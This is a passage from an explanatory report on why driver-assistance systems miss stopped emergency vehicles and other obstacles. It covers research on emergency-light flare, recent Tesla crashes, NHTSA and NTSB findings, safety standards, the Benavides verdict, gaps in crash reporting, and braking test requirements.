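Emergency scenes combine several of these difficulties. Police and fire crews stop in lanes where drivers expect moving traffic, often at night, and park at an angle to shield the people working behind them. Side views of vehicles are more common than views of overturned ones, because cameras record many of them at junctions. But on a freeway, the software may have to estimate how much of the lane an angled vehicle blocks.

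Cones and flares mark the closure. The software has to detect the cones and also recognize that a slanting row of them closes the lane beyond it. A burning flare is a small, very bright light close to the ground, and its smoke can drift across the view.

Flashing lights can disrupt a driver-assistance system's object detector. For *PaniCar*, researchers at Ben-Gurion University, the University of California, Irvine, and Fujitsu used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights, first for 15 seconds with the lights off and then for 15 seconds with them on. They ran four widely used detectors on every frame. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and in three of the detectors they fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the SSD detector's score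 went from 0.98 to 0.03.

The cause is flare, light that scatters inside the lens and changes the brightness of the car's image with every flash. The team found the effect, mainly in the dark, with cameras from seven commercial driver-assistance products. Adding tracking software did not solve the problem. Existing programs for removing flare made the pictures look better but hardly helped the detectors, and they were too slow to run in a car.

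The researchers' remedy uses a neural network to clean each frame, then passes it to a copy of the detector retrained on emergency vehicles. The original detector still processes the untouched frame to avoid losing detections. With two of the detectors, this raised the average score by 0.20 and the lowest scores by 0.33, at 30 to 50 frames per second.

The experiment used Tesla's camera but not its software, which the researchers could not obtain, so it does not show that a Tesla's own detector behaves this way. NHTSA told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" in some cases where flashing lights were in the driving path. Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme did not cover "adversarial modifications to the environment", a phrase that does not normally describe a police car with its lights on.

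Swings in the score matter most when time is short. If a light flashes twice a second and is on for half of each cycle, each flash lasts a quarter of a second, which is all the time available for detection in the 70 mph cut-out above. A long, clear approach includes many dark intervals in which the detector could recognise the vehicle, unless the software requires an unbroken run of detections. Flare is also a poor explanation for the Culver City crash, which happened in the morning.

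A crash in Fullerton, California, fits the experiment's conditions better. Just after midnight on June 13, 2024, a Tesla hit a patrol car that had its emergency lights on at the scene of a fatal crash, where police had put out flares. The officer outside the car and a dispatcher who had been riding in it got out of the way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). NBC Los Angeles' *Tesla on Autopilot crashes into police patrol car in Fullerton* reported that the patrol car was parked across the road to block traffic. The driver admitted to using his phone with the car in self-driving mode. Police did not confirm which system was on, if any, so the crash is weak evidence about the software.

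### Fairfield, October 13, 2026

At about 11:45 p.m. on October 13, 2026, four California Highway Patrol officers were investigating a fatal crash on Interstate 80 near Fairfield. They had closed four lanes with flares and cones and were directing traffic into the slow lane, according to CBS News' *Fairfield I-80 crash injures 2 CHP officers after Tesla hits patrol car*. Several emergency vehicles had their lights flashing. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) reported that a Tesla drove through the closure at freeway speed and hit a parked Dodge Charger patrol car.

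Two officers inside the patrol car suffered serious injuries and spent the night in hospital. Two more, who were standing behind it, ran out of the way. The Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old man from Sacramento, had minor injuries. Investigators said he was not drunk, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. He told them he had been asleep with FSD on.

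Digital Trends (2026) noted that nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was engaged, and that the police have not released the car's model or software version. The driver's account is plausible, since a car does not usually stay in its lane for long without help when its driver is asleep. But he could also have been driving manually and dozed off seconds earlier.

If FSD was on, an unusual viewing angle probably doesn't explain the crash, because the Tesla hit the patrol car from behind. KQED's description of the police video has the Tesla passing flares and cones before the impact, so parts of the scene were probably in view for longer than in a typical cut-out. Darkness and flashing lights could both have lowered the detector's scores. The software could also have recognised the patrol car but failed to brake.

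It is also unclear from the account how the car failed to notice that its driver was asleep. According to Digital Trends, Tesla monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera, and its manual warns that this monitoring does not work in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the eyes. The car's logs should show whether FSD was on, what the cameras detected and whether the car tried to wake the driver. As of October 20, the police had not said whether the Tesla recorded any alerts or what technical data they had obtained, according to Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026).

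## How investigators classify these crashes

After a crash like the one in Fairfield, several bodies may examine the same car for different reasons. NHTSA investigates whether the car has a safety defect, while the NTSB investigates what caused the crash and how to prevent another. Engineers determine whether something malfunctioned or the system was not good enough for the situation, and a court decides who has to pay. A single missed obstacle can therefore receive four or five different labels that do not contradict each other.

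### NHTSA and the question of a defect

NHTSA can press a manufacturer to recall cars with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In August 2021 it opened PE21020, a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot, because Teslas kept hitting emergency vehicles at crash scenes. By June 2022 it had counted 16 crashes into first-responder and road-maintenance vehicles and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002.

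The upgraded case was titled "Autopilot System Driver Controls". Its aim, according to the NHTSA *ODI Resume* (2024) that closed it, was to understand how Autopilot might undermine the driver's supervision. So although the investigation had started with cars that failed to stop for fire trucks and police cars, from June 2022 it was mainly about the driver.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and sorted them as follows:

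| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path ("frontal plane") | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to decide | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
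| Beta version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA drew its conclusions from the 467 crashes in the first three rows. All 13 fatal crashes among them were frontal-plane crashes. NHTSA attributes this to speed, because the car hits the obstacle without slowing down when neither the system nor the driver reacts. The agency set aside the other 489 crashes. These include the 75 with the beta version of Full Self-Driving, some of which may also have involved a missed obstacle.

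For 446 crashes up to August 2022, investigators studied onboard video, event data recorders and logs in detail. For the 510 crashes of the following year, they relied mostly on Tesla's own descriptions, with video and logs for only some of them. Frontal-plane crashes made up 32 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second. This drop is weak evidence that Tesla's software improved, because the method and the source of the crash reports changed at the same time.

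### How long the hazard was visible

For 109 of the 143 frontal-plane crashes in the first group, the data were good enough to measure how long the hazard had been in view. Investigators estimated when it would have entered the visual field of an attentive driver and measured the time from then to the impact:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
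| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. At 70 mph, a car covers 156 metres in that time, almost three times the distance it needs to stop under full braking. In 135 crashes for which NHTSA could establish the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all.

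NHTSA uses these figures as evidence that drivers were not paying attention, but they are also evidence about the car. The front camera sits at the top of the windscreen, so a hazard that a driver could see for five seconds was probably in the camera's view for about as long. The table does not include when, if ever, the software detected the hazard. Adding that time would make it possible to distinguish crashes in which the system detected nothing from those in which it detected something and the car kept going.

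The table has other limits. It leaves out 102 of the 211 frontal-plane crashes, and the ones with good data may not be typical of the rest. A hazard can also be visible before a driver can recognise it, as a dark truck 300 metres away may be. NHTSA gives no comparison with cars driven by hand, whose drivers also hit hazards they could have seen.

### Why the recall was about drivers

On December 12, 2023, after several conversations with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, including every model it had made with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists the subject as "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". The remedy was meant to make driver warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA's description of the remedy mentions nothing to help the car detect a stopped truck.

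A Level 2 system is allowed to miss hazards because the driver is supposed to catch them. NHTSA therefore treated an obstacle "outside of Autopilot's object or event detection response capabilities" as something the car would sometimes encounter. In the agency's view, the defect was that Tesla let people use a system with such limits without making sure they watched the road.

NHTSA has good evidence for this. Drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for being engaged. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which discouraged drivers from taking part. The other makers' Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while competitors generally used words like "assist" or "team".

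NHTSA listed detection among the things it compared between manufacturers, but neither of its two summaries gives any results for it. The summaries show that Autopilot demanded too little of the driver, but not whether it missed more stopped vehicles than Ford's or Cadillac's systems did.

The recall may not have solved even the problem it addressed. On April 25, 2024, the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 to check the remedy. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), lists 20 crashes of remedied cars in the same three categories. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had sent out further updates on related matters without making them part of the recall.

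In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, but that figure doesn't show whether the update works. The query appears to be still open as of November 2026.

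NHTSA's later cases, EA25001 on Ford's BlueCruise and EA26002 on Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, put detection closer to the centre.

### Probable cause

The NTSB has no power to order a recall. It investigates individual crashes, states a probable cause and recommends changes. Its wording has a fairly stable core, an inattentive driver who relied too much on the automation, with other parties added around it. For the two Ford crashes, this table gives the board's findings about each party, and for the four Tesla crashes the content of the probable cause:

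| Crash | The car's driver | The car and its maker | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Inattention due to overreliance | Design permitted long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance | Truck driver failed to yield |
| Culver City, 2018 | Inattention, overreliance, use against Tesla's guidance | Design permitted disengagement | – |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance | System limitations led Autopilot to steer out of the lane; weak driver monitoring | State agencies left the crash attenuator unrepaired |
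| Delray Beach, 2019 | Inattention due to overreliance | Design permitted disengagement; Tesla did not restrict use to suitable roads | Truck driver failed to yield; NHTSA had no method for checking safeguards |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Distraction by the central screen, and overreliance | Brief glances at the road reset the distraction timer | Driver of the stopped car was impaired by alcohol, which may have contributed |
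| Philadelphia, 2024 | Impairment, probable phone use, overreliance and speeding | Monitoring could not tell a phone in the line of sight from the road | – |

For the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, and it listed the driver-assistance system's design as a contributing factor. In Culver City, where no other driver had done anything wrong at that moment, the board included the design in the probable cause. In its Delray Beach report, the board also blamed the federal regulator, and its report on the Ford crashes again lists insufficient federal oversight among the safety issues.

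The board did not name the failure to detect the obstacle as a cause in any of the four Tesla crashes. Mountain View comes closest, because its probable cause begins with the system's limitations, but the limitation cited is that Autopilot steered towards the barrier. The board described the collision avoidance system's failure to detect the attenuator in the body of that report but left it out of the probable cause.

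"Overreliance" is also harder to establish than speeds and distances. The NTSB never interviewed the Ford's driver after the Philadelphia crash. It inferred overreliance from how she apparently held her phone, which kept her from getting distraction alerts, and from an alert to look back at the road 26 seconds before the crash. The inference is reasonable, but she was also well over the alcohol limit, and drunk drivers hit stopped cars without any automation. The evidence is stronger for the San Antonio crash, because the driver was looking mostly at the central screen while the car drove itself.

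The board concluded that the Fords failed to brake because a stationary vehicle, at night and at highway speed, was probably beyond what their collision avoidance systems could handle. The investigators did not examine whether current camera-and-radar systems can detect a stationary vehicle in such conditions, because no federal standard applied to collision avoidance systems when Ford built the cars. They compared the crashes with existing test protocols, found the crash conditions more demanding than any of the tests, and called the lack of an effective response "not unexpected".

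### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

Engineers have two international safety standards for two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions: a radar with a failed amplifier, a corrupted memory cell, or a software bug that makes the car do something other than what its specification requires. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), deals with hazards from a system in which nothing is broken. The cause of such a hazard is a functional insufficiency, and it comes in two forms:

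- With an **insufficiency of specification**, the designers did not ask the system to handle the situation. Tesla's engineers had not asked the Mountain View car to recognise crash attenuators.
- With a **performance insufficiency**, the designers did ask, but the sensors or software cannot do it well enough. The Mach-E's camera was supposed to recognise stopped cars and did not recognise the Elantra.

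An insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a situation that exposes it. The standard calls such a situation a triggering condition. Ford attributed the lack of emergency braking to a combination of speed, darkness and traffic around a stationary vehicle, which is more or less a list of triggering conditions.

The Philadelphia crash shows how investigators can tell the two kinds of hazard apart. The BlueCruise module stored variables used to monitor the forward camera for problems such as a blocked lens, and the NTSB reports that all of them had normal values. Emergency braking was switched on and nothing had disabled it. The evidence therefore suggests that the camera worked but the software did not recognise a car in the dark. A garage can replace a broken camera, but in this case a new camera of the same type would have missed the Elantra too.

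Some misses can be classified as both a performance insufficiency and an insufficiency of specification. Ford's speed limit on cruise-control braking for stationary vehicles is part of the specification, but it exists because of a weakness in the sensors. Failing to detect an overturned truck is a performance insufficiency if the specification covers trucks in any position, but an insufficiency of specification if it covers only vehicles seen from behind. Outsiders can rarely tell which applies, because manufacturers do not publish their specifications.

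ISO 21448 also sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer must look for unknown hazardous situations, then reduce the risk from all the known ones to an acceptable level. It can do that by improving the function, restricting where it works, or getting the driver to take over in time. The analysis must also cover foreseeable misuse, including driver inattention.

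By this scheme, a trailer crossing a highway was a known hazardous situation for Tesla by May 2016 at the latest. Banner died almost three years later when his car went under one at Delray Beach. An overturned truck was certainly a known hazardous situation too by June 2020, after the crash in Taiwan. It would be unfair to accuse the designers of those cars of breaking the full standard, which is voluntary and appeared only in 2022, but they could have applied the same reasoning without it.

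Investigators can also use SAE International's taxonomy, in which a Level 2 feature has limited object and event detection and response (OEDR) and the driver must handle the events it misses. The taxonomy sets no minimum for detection performance, so a system that misses one stopped truck in ten thousand and one that misses every second truck are both Level 2. The label therefore shows who was responsible for watching the road, but not how well the system performed.

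### Benavides v. Tesla

Courts decide only the claims that the parties bring, so they do not try to find every cause of a crash. The parties settled most claims over Autopilot before a jury could decide them. The main exception involved a stationary vehicle, though it was beside the road rather than on it.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car was going about 62 mph when it ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The speed limit was 45 mph, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot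 had locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings, once on that same drive. He could clear each lockout by shifting into park and back into drive.

*Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence law firm WSHB, explains that the judge dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, leaving those of a design defect and a failure to warn. The difference between manufacturing and design defects is roughly the engineers' distinction. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the car's design, whereas a design defect makes the car too dangerous even when it is built as intended. Florida courts test for a design defect partly by asking whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use.

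Tesla's (2025) motion to overturn the verdict lists three alleged design defects: Autopilot worked on a road it was not designed for, it did not make McGee pay enough attention, and its emergency braking responded only to objects in the lane. The third allegation concerns missed obstacles. According to Exlitem's *Jury Awards $329M in Fatal Florida Crash*, the plaintiffs also alleged that the car's sensors could not tell a parked vehicle from the scenery behind it and that Tesla should have used lidar or better radar.

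On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million against Tesla. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, the jury blamed the technology for letting McGee take his eyes off the road and not warning him that the road was ending. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) also interprets the verdict as accepting the arguments about unsuitable roads and weak driver monitoring.

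So the verdict is poor evidence that a jury considers a missed obstacle a defect. The case was also a poor test of that question because the Tahoe was off the road beyond a junction, where even a good system might have had no reason to treat it as an obstacle until the car had passed the stop sign. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In its own brief, Tesla argues that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped and that tests of the most advanced ones confirmed this. Tesla also says the plaintiffs' experts named no car from that year with all the features they wanted.

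It also mattered that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, whom no warning in an owner's manual could have reached. Marquette Law School notes that in most states, a driver suing Tesla would have collected nothing if he bore two thirds of the fault.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for not preventing reckless driving (brief summarised in Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).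 On November 9, 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court had not ruled by then.

### One crash under every label

The Delray Beach crash is a good case for comparing the labels because it has an NTSB report, a court history and a fairly clear account of what the sensors did. NHTSA has not published a classification of this crash, and nobody has formally applied the ISO standards to it, so the NHTSA and ISO rows apply the definitions to the facts the NTSB established.

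| Who asks | Question | Answer for Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Does the car have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk? | Yes, after recall 23V838: its controls did too little to keep the driver engaged. The crash fits the frontal-plane category |
| NTSB | What probably caused the crash? | The truck driver failed to yield, and the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on automation. Tesla's design and NHTSA's oversight contributed |
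| An engineer using ISO 26262 | Did something malfunction? | Nothing in the record suggests it |
| An engineer using ISO 21448 | Was the system insufficient for the situation? | Yes. Emergency braking was not designed for crossing traffic, and the camera did not track the trailer consistently. The trigger was a trailer crossing at highway speed in half-light |
| SAE's taxonomy | Whose job was it to detect the truck? | The driver's, because a Level 2 system has limited OEDR |
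| A court | Who must pay? | No verdict; the parties settled |

Before that settlement, a Florida appeal court ruled in 2025 that the evidence did not justify punitive damages against Tesla in the Delray Beach case. Tesla told Judge Bloom that the evidence in Benavides was materially identical and that she had to follow the ruling, but she let the $200 million stand. Two courts in Florida therefore treated similar conduct by Tesla differently, even within one column of the table.

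Only the ISO 21448 row is about the car's failure to register a trailer blocking the road, and that row is not an official finding.

### Did the system work as designed?

After such a crash, manufacturers generally say that the driver was responsible and that the system worked as designed. Critics answer that this does not address the system's failure to detect the obstacle.

The first claim is mostly true as far as it goes. An attentive driver would have prevented most of these crashes, and NHTSA's visibility table is strong support for that. But a crash of this kind needs two failures, a system that misses the obstacle and a driver who is not watching. With invented figures, suppose that cars with a Level 2 system come upon 1,000 stopped vehicles, that the system misses 10 percent of them, and that in 5 percent of those cases the driver is not watching either. The number of crashes is

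1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5

Halving the system's misses would prevent as many crashes as halving the drivers' inattention. The car may therefore also have been able to prevent a crash that the driver could have prevented.

There is still a good argument for working on the driver first, because people watch less closely when a system rarely fails. If the misses fell to 5 percent and drivers responded by looking away in 10 percent of cases, the number of crashes would still be 5. Better detection without better monitoring could achieve very little. NHTSA had a similar worry, that Autopilot's strengths invited too much confidence. But nobody has measured how large this effect is for missed stationary vehicles, and it would have to be very large to cancel the whole benefit.

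"Worked as designed" is a weak defence because it rules out only a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are by definition hazards in a system that works as designed. For example, if a manufacturer designs emergency braking to ignore crossing trucks, the system is working as designed when it fails to brake and the car drives under one.

The claim fits the Mountain View crash and the crashes into crossing trucks, because Tesla had not designed its systems to handle those situations. It fits the Culver City crash poorly, because Tesla's collision avoidance was supposed to recognise stopped vehicles in the lane. The Mach-E is harder to judge because the NTSB found the manual's information on emergency braking "somewhat conflicting" and considered it unclear whether the function should have been expected to help.

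The official record supports the critics' complaint fairly well. NHTSA's recall did not address detection, the NTSB did not examine whether the technology could have detected the stopped cars, and the jury in Benavides apparently decided on other grounds. Each body followed its own rules, but because drivers were to blame in nearly every case, nobody was obliged to find out how often the cars miss a stopped truck or whether a competitor's car would have braked.

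### What the crash data leave out

Nobody can work out from crash reports how often drivers brake in time when the system misses a stopped truck, because those cases usually lead to no crash and no report. The records contain almost only cases in which both the system and the driver failed, which is one reason the drivers in them look so consistently inattentive.

Tesla's data also omits many crashes. A car's automatic crash report reaches the company only if the car has a connection and its antenna survives. NHTSA found that Tesla receives data mostly for crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that the car had never reported to Tesla. Tesla's published safety figures give the miles driven per crash that sets off one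 of these devices, so they leave out most minor collisions, both with Autopilot and in manual driving.

Other manufacturers often know less about crashes involving their systems. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required them to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag, or left a vehicle needing a tow. Ford filed 35 such reports up to December 2025, according to the NTSB. It learned of 16 of the crashes from the driver or the driver's representative, only two from the car's own data, one from a search of social media, and another because the NTSB asked about it. Ford's data programmes do not transmit airbag deployments.

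Data may be missing even for well-known crashes. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford programme that records speed and BlueCruise status recorded nothing from the trip. In the San Antonio crash, its last data came from five and a half minutes before impact. No federal rule requires a car to record what its Level 2 system was doing, and the board concluded that NHTSA's figures on these crashes are probably incomplete.

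Finally, the public cannot read everything the regulator receives. On May 31, 2026, a truck ran off Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, came back onto the road and overturned across two lanes. A BMW driver stopped and got out to help. A Tesla Model 3 carrying five young men then hit him and the underside of the truck. He and two of the Tesla's passengers died. According to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, which relays Electrek's reporting, Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged" and that the car was traveling at 71 mph before the crash.

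This crash was nearly the same as the one in Fontana five years earlier, and both involved a person helping the truck driver. The public record doesn't include whether the car detected the truck, warned anyone or braked. Tesla withheld its description of the crash and the software version as confidential business information, so the public can't tell whether the car was on Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. "Verified Engaged" can mean only that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The report appeared among the September filings, more than three months after the crash.

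Tesla routinely redacts the crash descriptions in its reports. It also redacts whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* says that 99.9 percent of Tesla's reports have a redacted description, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. That figure may not be exact, but it is consistent with what other outlets found in individual reports. A company may have good reasons to protect details of its software, but a sentence about a car hitting a truck seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

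The crash counts that remain public are easy to misread. Tesla reported 264 crashes in September 2026, its highest monthly total so far by Electrek's count. But its fleet and the use of its systems have also grown, and Tesla does not publish mileage that outsiders can check. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more fatal crashes known from redacted federal records. NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla reports crashes.

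## What tests and regulations require

Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stopped cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia without braking, although the model did well in braking tests by three organisations. All three tested it at speeds well below those of the crashes. The organisations are NHTSA, whose New Car Assessment Program gives cars their US star ratings; the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers; and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates cars sold in Europe.

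### Test speeds and stopping distances

When Ford built the two cars, the US programme and IIHS tested automatic emergency braking (AEB) for a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph, according to the NTSB. Euro NCAP went up to 80 km/h, or about 50 mph. In April 2025, IIHS published a new test that goes up to 43 mph. With braking at 9 m/s² and no delay, these speeds compare with San Antonio as follows:

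| Stopped vehicle ahead | Speed | Distance to stop | Latest time to start braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US programme and IIHS, when Ford built the cars | 25 mph | 7 m | 0.6 s before impact |
| IIHS since April 2025 | 43 mph | 21 m | 1.1 s |
| Euro NCAP | 50 mph | 27 m | 1.2 s |
| San Antonio crash | 74.7 mph | 62 m | 1.9 s |

Suppose a system recognises a stopped car only when it is 30 metres away. It can stop in time in all of these tests, and its maker can advertise a top rating. At the San Antonio speed, it would hit the car at about 54 mph. A system that recognises the car at 100 metres would get the same result in a test at 25 mph.

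Low-speed braking has improved a great deal. In tests at up to 35 mph by AAA (2024), the American motoring association, cars from model years 2017 and 2018 avoided 51 percent of collisions, while 2024 models avoided all of them. But NHTSA's press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports preliminary results from the US rating programme in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The release gives no pass rates.

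NHTSA has also postponed its updated star ratings to model year 2027, according to CBT News' *NHTSA delays 5-Star Safety Ratings, new crash prevention rules until 2027*. The update adds automatic braking for pedestrians and several lane-keeping and blind-spot functions. Carmakers had asked for more time to redesign their cars.

Euro NCAP separately rates how adaptive cruise control and AEB work together. This assessment includes cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals another one 2 or 3 seconds away while the test car travels at up to 90 km/h (56 mph). However, the NTSB points out that the revealed vehicle is moving.

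That makes the test much easier. If the revealed vehicle is doing 50 km/h (an assumed figure), the test car only has to slow by 40 km/h, and under full braking it gets 7 metres closer to the vehicle while doing so. With 2 seconds to collision, the system has about 1.4 seconds to recognise the vehicle and decide to brake, compared with 0.6 seconds if the vehicle were stationary. A radar filter that removes stationary objects would also not remove the moving vehicle. Euro NCAP has not run these tests on a Mach-E.

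### What the test cars have to detect

The three programmes built their AEB tests around rear-end crashes. The test car approaches a vehicle that is stopped, moving slowly or braking in the same lane, so the camera sees the view its software was best trained to recognise. The newer IIHS test also uses a motorcycle and the back of a semitrailer as targets. Since 2023 Euro NCAP has tested braking for a car crossing at a junction, but the test uses an ordinary car as the target and is run at urban speeds.

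None of the rear-end scenarios involves a truck on its side, a trailer across the lane, debris or a concrete barrier. A car can therefore earn full marks with a detector that recognises only the backs of upright vehicles. Some cars with good ratings may well brake for an overturned truck, but buyers can't tell from the rating which ones would.

The first US federal standard for AEB in ordinary cars has the same gap. NHTSA's final rule of May 2024, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, requires a car to react to an imminent crash with a lead vehicle or a pedestrian. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the rule defines a lead vehicle as a test vehicle facing the same way as the car and ahead of it in the same lane.

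By that definition, the trailers at Williston and Delray Beach and the crash attenuator in Mountain View were not lead vehicles. The overturned trucks in Taiwan and Fontana were in the lane, but no test under the standard resembles them. The fire truck in Culver City is a doubtful case because it stood diagonally. Of the crashes described so far, the standard best fits those involving the two Fords, which hit upright cars from behind.

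### Barriers and roadworks in China

A crash in China drew attention to hazards that these tests leave out. On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway in Anhui province with its Level 2 system on. Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic to the other carriageway. According to data Xiaomi released three days later, the car detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, braked and steered, but the car hit a concrete barrier at roughly 97 km/h (60 mph), killing three young women.

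The system did register the obstacle. According to Xiaomi's timeline, the car crashed two to four seconds after the warning. A car travelling at 116 km/h needs 58 metres to stop under full braking, a distance it covers in 1.8 seconds at that speed, so immediate full braking might just have prevented the crash. But Xiaomi said that emergency braking on this version of the car did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals, which left only the driver and the Level 2 system's gentler braking to slow the car.

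In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi staged hazards for 36 production cars on a closed motorway. The scenarios included roadworks, a crashed vehicle at night and a cut-out. No car avoided all six hazards, and the best two, both Teslas, avoided five. Critics objected that conditions such as the gap to the vehicle ahead varied from car to car. This is a fair reason to distrust the ranking, since a small difference in the gap can decide whether a car stops in time. The overall result is harder to dismiss, because the cars failed in situations that drivers do meet.

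In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", the Chinese term for Level 2. The draft applies to the Level 2 system itself, whereas the US standard covers only emergency braking.

### FMVSS 127

The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, or FMVSS 127. It applies to new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. The NTSB summarises what it requires:

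| Hazard | Speed of the car | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle, including a stationary one | Up to 62 mph | Avoid the collision completely |
| Lead vehicle, including a stationary one | 62 to 90.1 mph | AEB must activate, with no minimum reduction in speed |
| Pedestrian | Up to 45.4 mph | Avoid the collision completely |

The requirements also apply at night with dipped headlights. To avoid a stationary car at 62 mph, the system must start full braking about 43 metres away, six times as far as at 25 mph. At night, it must therefore recognise the car where the headlights are already getting weak. Carmakers will probably need better cameras, radar or software to do this, because adjusting a threshold is unlikely to be enough. Some of those improvements should also help with hazards the standard doesn't cover.

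Above 62 mph the requirement is much weaker. Braking briefly just before impact would count as activation, although it would hardly change the outcome.

### San Antonio under the new standard

The NTSB estimated that braking could have cut the San Antonio impact speed from about 74 mph to 39 mph if the Mach-E had started to brake 45 metres from the Honda. The board derived that distance from the standard, which requires a car to avoid the collision at speeds up to 62 mph. At 62 mph, a car would have to start braking at least 45 metres away. The calculation assumes braking at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) on a dry, level road, and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force.

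This is a reasonable estimate of what a good system could do, but the standard doesn't guarantee that performance. Under the same assumptions, the Mach-E would have hit the Honda at about 54 mph if it had started braking 30 metres away, and at about 67 mph from 15 metres. Both would count as activation. The NTSB calls the benefit above 62 mph speculative.

The board nevertheless concludes that the standard's performance parameters address the circumstances of both Ford crashes. That conclusion is less convincing for San Antonio than for Philadelphia, because the posted limit in San Antonio was 70 mph and even a driver obeying it would have been going at a speed where the requirement is weak. At the 45 mph limit in Philadelphia, the standard would have required the Ford to avoid the Elantra completely.

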